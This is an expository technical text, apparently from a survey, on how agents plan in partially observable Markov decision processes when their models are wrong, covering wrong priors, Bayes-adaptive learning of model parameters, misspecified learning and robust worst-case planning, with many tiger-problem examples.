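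A wrong prior does less harm than other model errors. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2021) shows that filter stability limits the loss from a policy designed for the wrong prior. At each step, the agent in effect starts a new problem with its current belief as the prior. If that belief has converged to the correct one, the original error causes little further loss.

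They also show that using a wrong prior loses no value if the best achievable value is the same for every prior. With finitely many states, this follows because a fixed plan's value is linear in the prior. Suppose a plan achieves the best value at an assumed prior that gives every state some probability. Its value can't be higher at any other prior, and a linear function that reaches its maximum at such a prior must be constant. The plan is therefore optimal for every prior.

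Discounted totals rarely meet this requirement, but long-run averages often can. Demirci and colleagues prove that the optimal average reward is the same for all priors when K is below 1 and some continuity conditions hold. They also prove that a wrong prior then adds nothing to their average-reward bounds, although errors in T and O still add to them. The tiger agent with the wrong prior likewise lost reward only in its first round.

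### Models that look close but aren't

Total variation is a strict measure. If the true next position is exactly 1 m and the model predicts exactly 0.999 m, the distance is 2, the maximum. It would be convenient if weak convergence, a less strict notion of closeness, were enough. A sequence of models converges weakly to the truth if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges to its true value, so predictions of 0.9 m, 0.99 m, 0.999 m and so on converge to 1 m.

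Kara and Yüksel prove that weak convergence isn't enough in general. In their counterexample, an agent guesses a number between −1 and 1, and loses the square of its error at each step. Its observations are pure noise. The number starts at 1, and from 1 or −1 it jumps to 1 or −1 with equal probability. From anywhere else it goes to 0 and stays there. The assumed model is correct except that the jumps land slightly closer to 0, at 1 − 1/n or −1 + 1/n.

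After the first step, the best guess is 0 under both models, so the agent happens to act correctly. The true loss is then 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 9 with γ = 0.9. The assumed model predicts one loss of almost 1 and none after that, for a total of at most 0.9. Making n larger doesn't close this gap.

The same construction works for a wrong prior. Suppose T is correct, but the agent assumes that the number starts at 1 − 1/n instead of 1. The agent then expects the number to go to 0 immediately and predicts no loss. Again, the error in the assumed starting point can be as small as we like.

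Demirci and colleagues give an example with a sensor in which the agent's actions would suffer too. There are two possible states, and the true sensor returns a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 in both. The assumed sensor divides that range into n stripes, and returns numbers from the even stripes in one state and the odd stripes in the other. As n grows, the assumed sensor converges weakly to the true one. But however narrow the stripes are, an agent with the assumed model becomes certain of the state after a single reading, even though the reading carries no information about the state. If the states were the two positions of the tiger, the agent would listen once, open a door, and earn an average of −46 per round.

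Kara and Yüksel show that weak convergence is enough under extra continuity conditions. Nearby states and actions must lead to similar next states, in the assumed models as well as the true one, and the observation distribution must vary continuously in total variation. Their counterexample violates the condition on T because the number behaves quite differently at 1 than at 0.999.

With finitely many states and observations, the two notions of convergence agree and these examples can't arise. The examples matter when a designer replaces a continuous position with a grid. A distribution on a grid puts all its probability on a finite set of points, so its total variation distance from a smooth distribution is 2 no matter how fine the grid is. For this case, Demirci and colleagues give a version of their bound that measures the error in T by how far probability has to move. This version requires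 nearby states to produce similar observations, and it still measures the error in O by total variation.

### What worst-case bounds leave out

The distance between two models is the same whichever one is true. Mistaking an accuracy of 0.65 for 0.85 gives a distance of 0.4 between the true and assumed rows of O, and so does the opposite mistake. But in the standard tiger problem, overconfidence loses far more reward than underconfidence, so a bound that depends only on the distance must be large enough to cover the loss from overconfidence.

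The bounds also add the errors in T, O and R, so they don't account for errors that cancel, as when the overconfident agent behaved well because it exaggerated the tiger's penalty. And they assume the worst belief and the worst action at each step, even if the agent never reaches that belief or takes that action. In the tiger problem, opening a door erases any error in the agent's belief, but K is calculated from listening, the action that reduces such error least.

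The bounds are more informative about what happens as a model improves. When the contraction requirements hold, halving the errors in T and O halves the bound on the resulting loss, and a tiny error in total variation can't cause a sudden large loss. A designer can use this when refining a grid or calibrating a sensor. To calculate the bound, though, the designer needs an upper limit on the model's distance from the true one, which has to come from measurements.

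## Learning the model by including it in the belief

An agent can make some of those measurements itself by estimating T and O while it runs. Earlier sections dealt with a dirty lens or a draining battery by adding it to the state. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) does the same with the unknown entries of T and O. In its Bayes-adaptive POMDP, the hidden state is the ordinary state plus a set of counts, and the agent keeps one belief over both. The counts summarise what the agent would know about T and O if it had seen every state so far.

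### Counts as hidden state

The counts define Dirichlet distributions, which are probability distributions over lists of probabilities. Suppose the agent doesn't know the probability p of hearing a left sound when the tiger is on the left, and starts with counts of 5 for left sounds and 3 for right sounds. Its density for p is then proportional to p⁴(1 − p)², which has a mean of 5/8. If the agent hears a left sound and knows that the tiger is on the left, Bayes' rule adds 1 to the first count, and the mean becomes 6/9.

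Larger counts make the agent slower to learn. Counts of 50 and 30 have the same mean as counts of 5 and 3, which is 0.625. But if 85% of sounds are correct, raising the mean to 0.80 takes about 280 sounds with the larger counts, compared with 28 with the smaller ones.

An agent that can't see the tiger doesn't know which count to increase, so it keeps every possibility. Write φ for the transition counts and ψ for the observation counts. For each combination (s, φ, ψ) in the belief and each possible next state s', the update creates a new combination with weight

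b(s,φ,ψ) × T_φ(s'|s,a) × O_ψ(o|s',a)

where T_φ and O_ψ are the means implied by the counts. It adds 1 to the count for moving from s to s' and 1 to the count for observing o in s', then divides all the weights by their total. This is the ordinary belief update on a larger state. The enlarged problem has infinitely many states, but its model is fully known.

Ross and colleagues use the tiger problem as a test, with T and R known and the accuracy of listening unknown. The prior counts are (5, 3, 3, 5), where the first two are for left and right sounds when the tiger is on the left, and the last two are for left and right sounds when it is on the right. These counts give an expected accuracy of 62.5%, while the true accuracy is 85%. The table shows how the belief changes as the agent hears two sounds from the left, starting with the tiger equally likely to be on either side.

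| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, counts (5, 3, 3, 5) | 0.5, counts (5, 3, 3, 5) |
| After one left sound | 0.625, counts (6, 3, 3, 5) | 0.375, counts (5, 3, 4, 5) |
| After two left sounds | 0.714, counts (7, 3, 3, 5) | 0.286, counts (5, 3, 5, 5) |

The first left sound has probability 5/8 if the tiger is on the left and 3/8 if it is on the right. The second has probability 6/9 or 4/9, because each column now has its own counts. After two left sounds, an agent that was certain of an accuracy of 0.625 would assign probability 0.735 to the tiger being on the left. The learning agent assigns 0.714, because it allows for the possibility that it tends to hear "left" wherever the tiger is.

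The agent has also learned a little about how accurate its hearing is. Averaged over the two tiger positions, the expected accuracy is still exactly 0.625 after one sound, because the agent has nothing to check that sound against. It rises to 0.634 after two sounds that agree and falls to 0.613 after two that disagree.

The prior also has to indicate which sound goes with which side. With counts of (4, 4, 4, 4), the belief about the tiger would stay at 0.5 however many sounds the agent heard. Every history fits accurate hearing with the tiger on one side as well as it fits reversed hearing with the tiger on the other, so the two models are observationally equivalent. (Seeing the reward after opening a door would distinguish them, but by convention the agent doesn't update on rewards.) Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017) warn more generally, in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*,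 that the agent's belief about the counts might not approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, even though the correct counts, which depend on the states that actually occurred, do.

### A belief that grows at every step

Each component of the belief corresponds to one or more possible sequences of states. Ross and colleagues prove that there are at most |S|ᵗ⁺¹ components after t steps. The number grows slowly in the tiger problem, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens, and the number of possible sequences doubles only when the agent opens a door. For a robot with 26 possible positions, the upper limit after five steps is about 309 million.

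The problem becomes finite if we stop increasing the counts once they are large. Going from 5 out of 8 to 6 out of 9 changes the estimate by 0.04, but going from 500 out of 800 to 501 out of 801 changes it by less than 0.001. Ross and colleagues derive a cap on the counts that guarantees any desired precision, but it is very conservative. For the tiger problem with γ = 0.75, the cap that guarantees a loss of at most 1 allows the counts for each tiger position to add up to about 390,000, which gives too many combinations for any planner to enumerate.

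The more practical approach is to keep only K components at each step. Ross and colleagues describe three ways to choose them:

- Draw them at random, as in a particle filter.
- Keep the K most probable. This gives the smallest total variation distance from the exact belief, but it biases the agent towards whatever it already considers likely.
- Keep components that differ in ways that matter for future reward, using a bound on how much the value can change between two sets of counts.

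All three can discard the component with the correct counts, just as the caver's filter lost his location while he rested. The agent may then have to relearn those counts.

### Reward, the state and the model

In the standard tiger problem, the agent listens only to find the tiger. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the same sound also improves its estimate of its own hearing accuracy, which helps in every later round. An agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.65 when the truth is 0.85 earns a reward of 0.35 per step instead of 1.08. Correcting that mistake adds about 730 in reward if 1,000 steps remain, enough to justify a lot of extra listening, but only about 7 if ten steps remain.

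Each kind of information also helps the agent get the other. Once the agent is nearly sure that the tiger is on the left, it can use each further sound to check almost directly how accurate its hearing is, so listening can still be worthwhile after the agent knows enough to open a door.

An optimal policy for the enlarged problem balances immediate reward, information about the state and information about the model. It needs no separate bonus for exploring because the counts are part of the state, so the value function already includes the benefit of better counts. "Optimal" here means best on average over the models in the prior, weighted by their prior probability. An optimal policy can therefore still do badly in a world with low prior probability.

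Nobody can compute this policy exactly except in tiny cases. Ross and colleagues search a fixed number of steps ahead, and each extra step multiplies the computation by |A|·|Ω|. In the tiger problem they look three steps ahead, too few to show the benefit of an estimate that takes 30 sounds to improve. Such an agent learns mostly as a by-product of looking for the tiger, although its model and rewards improved with experience in their simulations.

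Katt and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and tries promising actions most often. Copying the counts for every simulation was the bottleneck in larger problems, so they draw one complete T and O from the counts at the start of each simulation and keep them fixed until it ends. They prove that, with enough simulations, this gives the same answer as updating the counts along the way.

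### Estimating T and O from a record

A designer with a long record of actions and observations can estimate T and O without a prior. Spectral methods measure how often short sequences of observations occur, then use matrix or tensor decompositions to find the T and O that would produce those frequencies. Likelihood methods search for the T and O that make the whole record most probable. The log-likelihood of a record is the sum of ln Pr(o|a,b) over its steps. An ordinary belief update computes each Pr(o|a,b) to normalize the belief, then discards it. The usual search procedure is the Baum–Welch algorithm, which computes how probable state sequences are under its current T and O, re-estimates T and O from the expected counts, and repeats.

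Unlike Baum–Welch, a spectral method can't get stuck in a poor local solution. It also has error bounds for a finite amount of data, but it needs strong assumptions. In *A PAC RL Algorithm for Episodic POMDPs*, Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill (2016) used one to build a learning algorithm that is near-optimal in all but a polynomial number of episodes, which they believed was the first with such a guarantee for POMDPs. They assumed that the agent can reach any state within two steps, and that T, O and the reward distribution have full rank for every action. Different beliefs must therefore predict different observations, as in the theorem of Golowich and colleagues.

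The tiger problem does not meet these conditions. Opening a door leaves the tiger equally likely to be on either side, wherever it was before, so T does not have full rank for that action, and neither does O. Guo and colleagues argue that the conditions suit tasks that mainly gather information, such as medical diagnosis or finding out what a user wants. They admit that applying their bound directly would require an impractical number of samples.

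Actions cause a further problem, because separate estimates for each action may number the hidden states differently. State 2 under "listen" might be state 5 under "open", so a planner that combined the two estimates would confuse different states. Guo and colleagues avoid this by combining the previous action, the state and the next action into a single hidden state and learning one model.

Unlike a predictive state representation, a model with explicit T and O lets a designer attach new rewards to the hidden states without relearning the model. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) tries this in two simulated hallways. In one, the planner gets an extra reward in the state with the most random observations, which the designer can identify only from the estimated O.

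### From a good likelihood to the right parameters

Likelihood methods don't need O to have full rank, but for a long time researchers knew little about how accurate the estimates of T and O would be after a finite amount of data. A model can predict a record well and still have the wrong parameters. In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) prove that this can't happen under certain conditions.

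Take any candidate model whose log-likelihood on n observations is at most G below that of the true model. Under their conditions, and with enough data, the total error in its T and O is at most a constant times

√(H/n)

after matching up the labels of the states. H is G plus a term that grows with the number of free parameters and the logarithm of n. If G stays fixed, quadrupling the data roughly halves the bound. If the candidate loses some fixed amount of log-likelihood per observation, G grows in proportion to n and the bound doesn't shrink.

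The proof first shows that if G is small, the candidate's forecasts of the next one and two observations are close to the true forecasts, on average over the record. Recovering the parameters from these forecasts requires further assumptions. When there are at least as many observations as states, T and O must have full rank, the policy that collects the data must try every action with some minimum probability, and the process must keep returning to every state. The beliefs that arise along the record then vary enough to determine each entry of T and O.

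When there are fewer possible observations than states, single observations can't separate the states, so Zhang and colleagues use sequences of them. Spaan's robot, with 26 positions and two possible readings, would need sequences of at least five. But the theorem also requires every two states to have different observation distributions. Most of that robot's positions look the same, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the four-cell corridor fails for the same reason. Recovering T and O can be impossible without this condition. Some problems that meet it still need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of states, unless past observations also reveal enough about the current state.

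The result applies to any candidate with a small enough G, however the designer found it. It doesn't provide a way to find one, and Baum–Welch can still stop at a poor solution. If the designer's reward refers to "tiger on the left", someone also has to work out which recovered state corresponds to that label.

A different kind of guarantee limits regret, which is the difference between what the optimal policy would earn on average over N steps and what the learning agent actually earns. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2025) gives an algorithm for an agent that knows O but has to learn T. This reasonably describes a robot whose sensors come with a specification but whose surroundings are new. The algorithm's regret grows in proportion to √(N log N), so the average loss per step goes to zero. Earlier methods for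 this setting had regret of order N^(2/3), or measured regret only against policies that try every action with some minimum probability. Ignoring constants, regret after a million steps is about 3,700 at the new rate and 10,000 at the old one.

The guarantee requires that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step, so it doesn't cover a tiger that stays put. It also requires observations that distinguish the states and a planner that can solve each estimated POMDP optimally. Zhang and colleagues report that Russo and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 to agents that don't know O either, with regret of a similar order, but still only for problems with at least as many observations as states.

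### When no candidate is true

These guarantees all assume that the true model is one of the candidates. A Dirichlet prior with positive counts gives some probability density to every possible T and O over its listed states, so it can go wrong only if the list is incomplete or the true distributions change. Suppose an agent hears 1,000 sounds with an accuracy of 0.85, and then its microphone deteriorates and the accuracy falls to 0.65. Even if the agent always finds out where the tiger was, its estimate of the accuracy after another 1,000 sounds is about 0.75, because the counts give old and new sounds equal weight.

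The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian whose candidates are all false. With enough independent data, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

D(p‖q) = Σₒ p(o) ln[p(o)/q(o)]

where p is the true distribution of observations and q is the candidate's. The reason is simple. Each observation adds ln[q₁(o)/q₂(o)] to the log-odds of candidate 1 against candidate 2, and the average of this under p is D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁). The log-odds therefore drift steadily towards the closer candidate, and the agent becomes certain of a model that is false.

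If two candidate models are equally close to the truth, the log-odds between them have no drift. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) builds on Berk's result, and *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) mentions a fair coin that an agent believes lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time. Each toss moves the log-odds up or down by ln 3 with equal probability, so the belief never settles.

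The closest candidate is the one that predicts best, but it may not be the best one to act on. Suppose the tiger agent hears correctly with probability 0.75 but considers only 0.60 and 0.85 as possible values. It finds out where the tiger was after each round, so it can check whether each sound was correct.

| Candidate accuracy | Divergence from the truth | Opens at a lead of | True reward per step |
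|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.050 | 9 | −0.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.034 | 2 | −1.00 |

The posterior settles on 0.85, and after about 430 sounds the odds in its favour are typically around a thousand to one. The agent then opens doors too early and does no better than if it had listened forever. It would have lost less than half as much with the candidate that Bayes' rule rejected. (With the correct accuracy, it would wait for a lead of four and earn about 0.10.)

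### When the agent's actions determine the data

Berk's agent only watches, but an agent that acts also influences which data it gets, so the closest candidate can depend on its policy, and its policy depends on which candidate it believes. Esponda and Pouzo call a policy and a belief a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the policy is optimal under the belief and the belief puts all its probability on the candidates closest to the truth, where closeness weights each situation and action by how often the policy produces it. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will settle down.

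Actions that the agent never takes have zero weight, so the data don't constrain its beliefs about them. For example, suppose the tiger problem has an extra action, with a reward of −2, that lets the agent ask a keeper who always knows where the tiger is. The agent's model of listening is correct, but it considers only two accuracies for the keeper, 0.5 and 0.6. Under either one, listening has a higher reward and is more informative, so the agent never asks. It earns 1.08 per step, and everything it observes fits its model. If it asked the keeper and then opened the safe door, it would earn 8 every two steps, or 4 per step.

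An agent with a correct list of candidates can also get into this position by not experimenting enough. A few trials would get that agent out, but they wouldn't help here. If the agent were made to ask ten times and the keeper was right every time, the posterior would move towards 0.6, the closest candidate, and the agent would go back to listening. Ten correct answers have a probability of only 0.006 at that accuracy, but no other candidate makes them more likely.

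Esponda and Pouzo extend the theory to Markov decision processes, where actions change the state. Their agents see the state, so the theorem doesn't cover the keeper example, although the mechanism is the same. The result holds for agents that discount the future heavily enough. For more patient agents, it also requires that they have come to expect no further observation to change their beliefs. With finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium always exists under mild conditions on the candidates, but *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example with infinitely many in which no equilibrium exists, because the process has no stationary distribution.

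A wrong model can also persist when the data do contradict it. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells on average 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher. Charging 2 is better, since it brings in 68 instead of 20. The monopolist assumes that demand is a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5, but the true values are 42 and 4. If it always charged 2, the best-fitting values of a and b would predict 10 sales at the higher price, for revenue of 100, so it would want to switch. If it always charged 10, all the values that fit would predict more revenue at 2, so it would want to switch back.

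In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 one time in 36. It then believes that a is 40 and b is 10/3, so it expects revenue of 66.7 at either price. When it charges 10, it expects to sell 6.7 units but sells 2 on average. It keeps expecting 6.7 because no other candidate values of a and b fit its sales record better.

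## Planning for the worst model in a set

A learning agent needs a prior over models, and a designer may have no good reason to prefer one prior to another. Robust planning does without it. The designer supplies a set of possible T and O, known as the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy that does best under its own worst member of the set:

max_π min_m V(π, m)

Here V(π, m) is the expected total reward of policy π if model m is true. If the true model is in the set, the agent earns at least this max–min value on average.

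Suppose the tiger agent's hearing accuracy is either 0.85 or 0.65, and the designer has to choose one lead and keep it. The table gives the reward per step.

| Opens at a lead of | If accuracy is 0.85 | If accuracy is 0.65 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | −3.94 | −1.43 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −1.46 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.80 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.62 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0.15 | −0.58 | −0.22 |

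The lower accuracy is the worse case in every row, so a robust designer chooses a lead of six. A designer who averages over the two models chooses four if they are equally likely, and three if the higher accuracy has a probability of 90%. The robust choice guarantees −0.58, but it gives up most of the available reward if the agent's hearing is good.

In this example, robust planning is ordinary planning with a pessimistic parameter value. More often, the worst model depends on the policy, and the problem becomes a game against an opponent that picks the model, conventionally called nature.

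### One history, several beliefs

When the agent can see the state, the game is often manageable. The value of a state satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ min_T Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) V(s')]

A planner can take the worst case separately for each state and action if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the choice of model for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how this assumption makes it possible to compute optimal policies efficiently.

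*Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) gives an example that isn't rectangular. An untreated sick patient stays sick with the same probability in each of two periods, either 0.5 or 0.9. If the physician learned in the first period that the probability is 0.5, leaving the patient untreated in the second is worth −15 and treating him is worth −16. If she learned nothing, the worst case for leaving him untreated is −19, so she should treat him.

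Under partial observability, an agent has to infer the state, and each model gives it a different belief, even if the set of models is rectangular. This problem doesn't arise when the agent can see the state. The table lists the possible probabilities that the tiger is on the left for an agent that starts with an even belief.

| Sounds heard | Accuracy is 0.85 or 0.65 throughout | Accuracy can change with each sound |
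|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.65 |
| Left, left | 0.97, 0.78 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.78 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |

There are never more than two beliefs if the accuracy is fixed, but there are n + 1 after n sounds if it can change. When it can change, a left sound and a right sound no longer cancel, because one may have been more reliable than the other.

Rasouli and Saghafian prove that, under a form of rectangularity, this set of beliefs is enough to predict what may happen next. But it isn't enough for choosing an action, so it can't replace the history as a single belief does in an ordinary POMDP. In their counterexample, a physician has treated a patient without knowing whether he was healthy or sick, and must now decide whether to treat him again. Treating a healthy patient has a reward of −50, and treating a sick one −20. If he was healthy, he still is, and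 if he was sick, there is an even chance that he has recovered.

| | Reward so far | Worst future reward, no treatment | Worst future reward, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient was healthy | −50 | −5 | −4.5 |
| Patient was sick | −20 | −10 | −10.25 |

If she counts only the future, the worst case is −10 without treatment and −10.25 with it, so she should not treat. If she also counts the past, the worst total is −55 without treatment and −54.5 with it, so she should treat.

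The physician picks the action that suits a healthy patient because the objective is the worst total, which comes from the case in which the patient was healthy. This resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, since the past affects the choice. In an ordinary POMDP it would not, because the past adds the same expected amount to every option. The choice follows from the objective, so anyone who finds it unreasonable disagrees with the objective itself.

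Rasouli and Saghafian address this by storing each possible belief with the expected reward so far under the models that lead to it. If several models lead to the same belief, the agent needs only the lowest expected reward. The resulting set of pairs is an adequate summary of the history, but it can be far larger than one belief. They also show that a planner can reduce computation by discarding every model in the uncertainty set that is a mixture of others in the set.

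### Three ways to keep a single belief

The first robust formulation avoided sets of beliefs. Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, puts nature's choice inside the equation for the value of a belief:

V(b) = maxₐ min_{T,O} [Σₛ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o|a,b) V(b')]

Both Pr(o|a,b) and b' depend on the T and O that nature picks. POMDP algorithms exploit the convexity of V in b. The minimum of several convex functions usually isn't convex, but Osogami proves that V still is if the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A minimax theorem then lets him swap the order of the minimum over models and the maximum over plans, which leaves a maximum of functions that are linear in b. There may be infinitely many of these functions, even with finitely many steps left, so his algorithm keeps a finite number and computes a lower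 bound on V.

While it runs, Osogami's agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule with the worst-case T and O. If the accuracy of listening can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85, the worst case is 0.65 at every belief, because less accurate listening never helps the agent. After two left sounds, the agent therefore assigns probability 0.78 to the tiger being on the left, even if the true accuracy is 0.85 and the correct probability is 0.97. The agent uses this belief to act cautiously, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of where the tiger is.

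Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity*, assume instead that T and O take new values at each step, drawn from an unknown distribution. The designer sets bounds on that distribution's moments, such as its mean, and the agent plans for the worst distribution within them. Suppose the accuracy of each listen lies between 0.65 and 0.85, with a mean of at least 0.80. Because the value function is convex, variation around 0.80 can only help an agent that later learns how accurate each listen was. The worst distribution therefore gives exactly 0.80 every time. The best lead at that accuracy is three. If the true accuracy is 0.85, an agent using that lead earns 0.98 per step, compared with 0.15 for a lead of six.

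Nakao and colleagues' agent keeps a single belief because it learns the actual T and O at the end of each step and uses them in Bayes' rule. They call this assumption "rather restrictive", but defend it with cases where side information arrives late. In a flu epidemic, for example, officials choose restrictions first, and later use data on humidity, travel and the evolution of the virus to work out how the epidemic was spreading and how likely infected people were to visit a doctor. This example seems optimistic, because such data would only give an estimate of T and O, with errors of its own. Nakao and colleagues interpret Osogami's formulation as relying on the same assumption, which would justify a single belief there too.

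*Robust Control of Partially Observable Failing Systems* (Kim, 2016) deals with the maintenance of machines whose wear is hidden. The agent computes its belief from a nominal model, the designer's best guess. Nature may then replace that belief, and the probabilities of the next belief, with worse ones. Kim limits these changes with a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between nature's choice and the nominal one, rather than with a fixed set of models.

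In the tiger problem, opening the right-hand door after two left sounds has an expected reward of 6.7 under the agent's belief. With a penalty of 100 per unit of divergence, nature raises the probability that the tiger is behind that door from 0.03 to 0.09, and opening it is worth 4.1 including the penalty. With a penalty of 30, nature raises the probability to 0.55. Opening the door is then worth −13, so the agent keeps listening. Instead of drawing a sharp boundary around the plausible models, the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, which is no easier to justify.

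### When nature chooses

These formulations differ in when nature chooses, though this is not always stated. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) calls this property stickiness and illustrates it with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, so nature chooses once (full stickiness). Wind changes, so nature chooses again at each step (zero stickiness). In an intermediate case, a city might try out different positions for the monitors around its no-fly zones and then fix them permanently.

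In a fully observed problem with a rectangular set in which each state and action varies independently, full and zero stickiness give the same value. The agent needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its first choice. In a POMDP the agent's actions depend on past observations, and nature can lower the agent's reward by adapting its choices to them. Bovy and colleagues construct a small rectangular example in which the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if nature chooses once and 65½ if it can keep changing its choice, and the optimal policies also differ.

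That gap is small, but the order of play can matter much more. In another of their examples, nature picks a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the agent's action first, it picks whichever extreme is worse for the agent, who gets 30 whatever the action. If nature has to choose first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent gets 150.

Bovy and colleagues sort earlier work by these assumptions. Osogami's method and that of Nakao and colleagues let nature choose anew at each step, after seeing the action. Two later methods, from 2020 and 2021, have nature choose once, before the agent acts. Saghafian's 2018 paper defines its problem with a single fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm assumes that nature keeps changing the model, so the resulting policy is for a different problem from the one the paper defines.

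They also prove that the game has an equilibrium when the horizon is finite, so a best worst-case policy exists. They leave open whether this holds for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

### A short list of candidate models

Sometimes the uncertainty set is just a list of models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird, each with their own T, O and R. One of the models is true throughout. Methods that require a convex, rectangular set fit this problem poorly, because such a set includes models that neither expert believes, which combine one expert's figures for one state with another's for the next.

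Requiring the set of models to be convex can by itself make an agent too cautious. Suppose the tiger agent's hearing is either 85% accurate or reversed, which makes it 15% accurate. If the agent learns after each round where the tiger was, it can soon tell which accuracy is correct. But a convex set that contains both accuracies also contains 50%, at which hearing is useless, and an agent that plans for that case never opens a door.

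Bovy and colleagues show that a problem with a list of models is equivalent to a single POMDP in which an adversary picks the prior. The hidden state includes the number of the true model, as in a Bayesian treatment, but nature decides how probable each model is. With a finite horizon, the minimax theorem gives

max_π min_m V(π, m) = min_w max_π Σ_m w(m) V(π, m)

where w is a prior over the models. The right-hand side is the value for an agent that averages over models with the least favourable prior. In the tiger example, that prior puts all its weight on an accuracy of 0.65.

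A policy that is optimal under the least favourable prior may not be robust. Suppose action a earns 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, and action b does the reverse. The least favourable prior gives the two models equal probability, and under it both actions are optimal. But an agent that always takes a earns 0 if the second model is correct, while one that chooses between a and b by tossing a fair coin averages 0.5 in either model. The robust policy here has to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary POMDP.

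Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that an agent with n models needs only to choose at random, at the start, among at most n deterministic policies. The agent keeps one belief per model and drops a model when it receives an observation that is impossible under that model. These beliefs determine what the agent can still achieve under each model, but the plan it made at the start determines the trade-off between models.

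Brice and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same class as solving one POMDP over a finite horizon. Their exact algorithm is much faster than the earlier one but still slow in practice. It took 15 minutes to plan six steps for a robot with two candidate models and 48 reachable states, and the longest horizon they solved was seven steps.

Worst-case planning over a list also requires rewards to be on the same scale in every model, as Bovy and colleagues warn. For example, adding 100 to the rewards in only one expert's model can stop that model from ever being the worst case, so it no longer affects the plan.

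### How large to make the set

The usual objection to robust planning is that it is too cautious, and the tiger example supports this objection. The agent with a lead of six earns 0.15 per step when it could earn 1.08. It could work out its accuracy from what it hears, but the worst-case objective gives the agent no reason to, because the guarantee depends only on what happens at an accuracy of 0.65. Any policy that might wrongly switch to a shorter lead would lower that guarantee.

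Nakao and colleagues reply that the designer can adjust the set to the amount of data. Suppose a designer who can see the tiger tests the agent's hearing, finds that 85% of sounds are correct, and plans for the lower end of an approximate 95% confidence interval. With 20 sounds, the lower end is about 0.69 and the best lead is five. With 100 sounds, it is 0.78 and the best lead is three. The designer needs about 5,000 sounds to justify a lead of two, which is the best choice for an accuracy of 0.85.

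The resulting guarantee is weaker. The lower end of such an interval is above the true accuracy about one time in 40. More seriously, the interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for a microphone that deteriorates after the test. If the designer chooses a lead of three and the accuracy falls to 0.65, the agent earns −1.46 per step, compared with −0.58 for the agent that planned for 0.65 from the start.

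The test also depended on someone who could see the tiger. Without such a person, the designer can't use data to rule out observationally equivalent models, and has to exclude some of them on other grounds to get a less cautious policy.

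## Simulations in which the agent starts with a wrong model

In a simulation, the experimenter always knows the true state, such as where the tiger is in the tiger problem. She runs the world with one model and gives the agent another, so she knows exactly how wrong the agent's model is and can measure how much reward the agent loses because of the error. To separate that loss from the difficulty of the problem itself, she also needs to run an agent with the correct model in the same world.

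### Starting with the wrong counts

Ross and colleagues ran such tests in 2011 on their Bayes-adaptive agent, whose belief includes counts for the unknown entries of T and O. In the tiger problem, the starting counts imply a hearing accuracy of 62.5%, while the true accuracy is 85%. Each simulation lasts 100 episodes. An episode ends when the agent opens a door, and the agent keeps its counts for the next one. The researchers averaged the results of 1,000 simulations and compared the learning agent with two that don't learn, one that uses the starting counts throughout and one that uses the true accuracy.

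The agent's model and rewards improved with experience, but the improvement depended on how the agent stored its belief. It did well when it kept only two combinations of state and counts, either the two most probable or two chosen to limit the error in value. It did much worse when it drew combinations at random, even with 64 of them.

An agent that underestimates its hearing recovers fairly easily, because it listens more before opening a door and so collects more data per episode. An agent that overestimates its hearing opens doors too early, so it earns less reward and collects less data.

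*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for agents that don't learn. Agents that underestimate their sensor's accuracy make more observations than they need but stay safe, while those that overestimate it commit too early and succeed less often. The tested agent receives an explicit bonus for information, which reportedly softens the effect of overconfidence. The bonus has a limited effect because it shrinks as the belief approaches certainty, and an overconfident agent's belief does so too soon.

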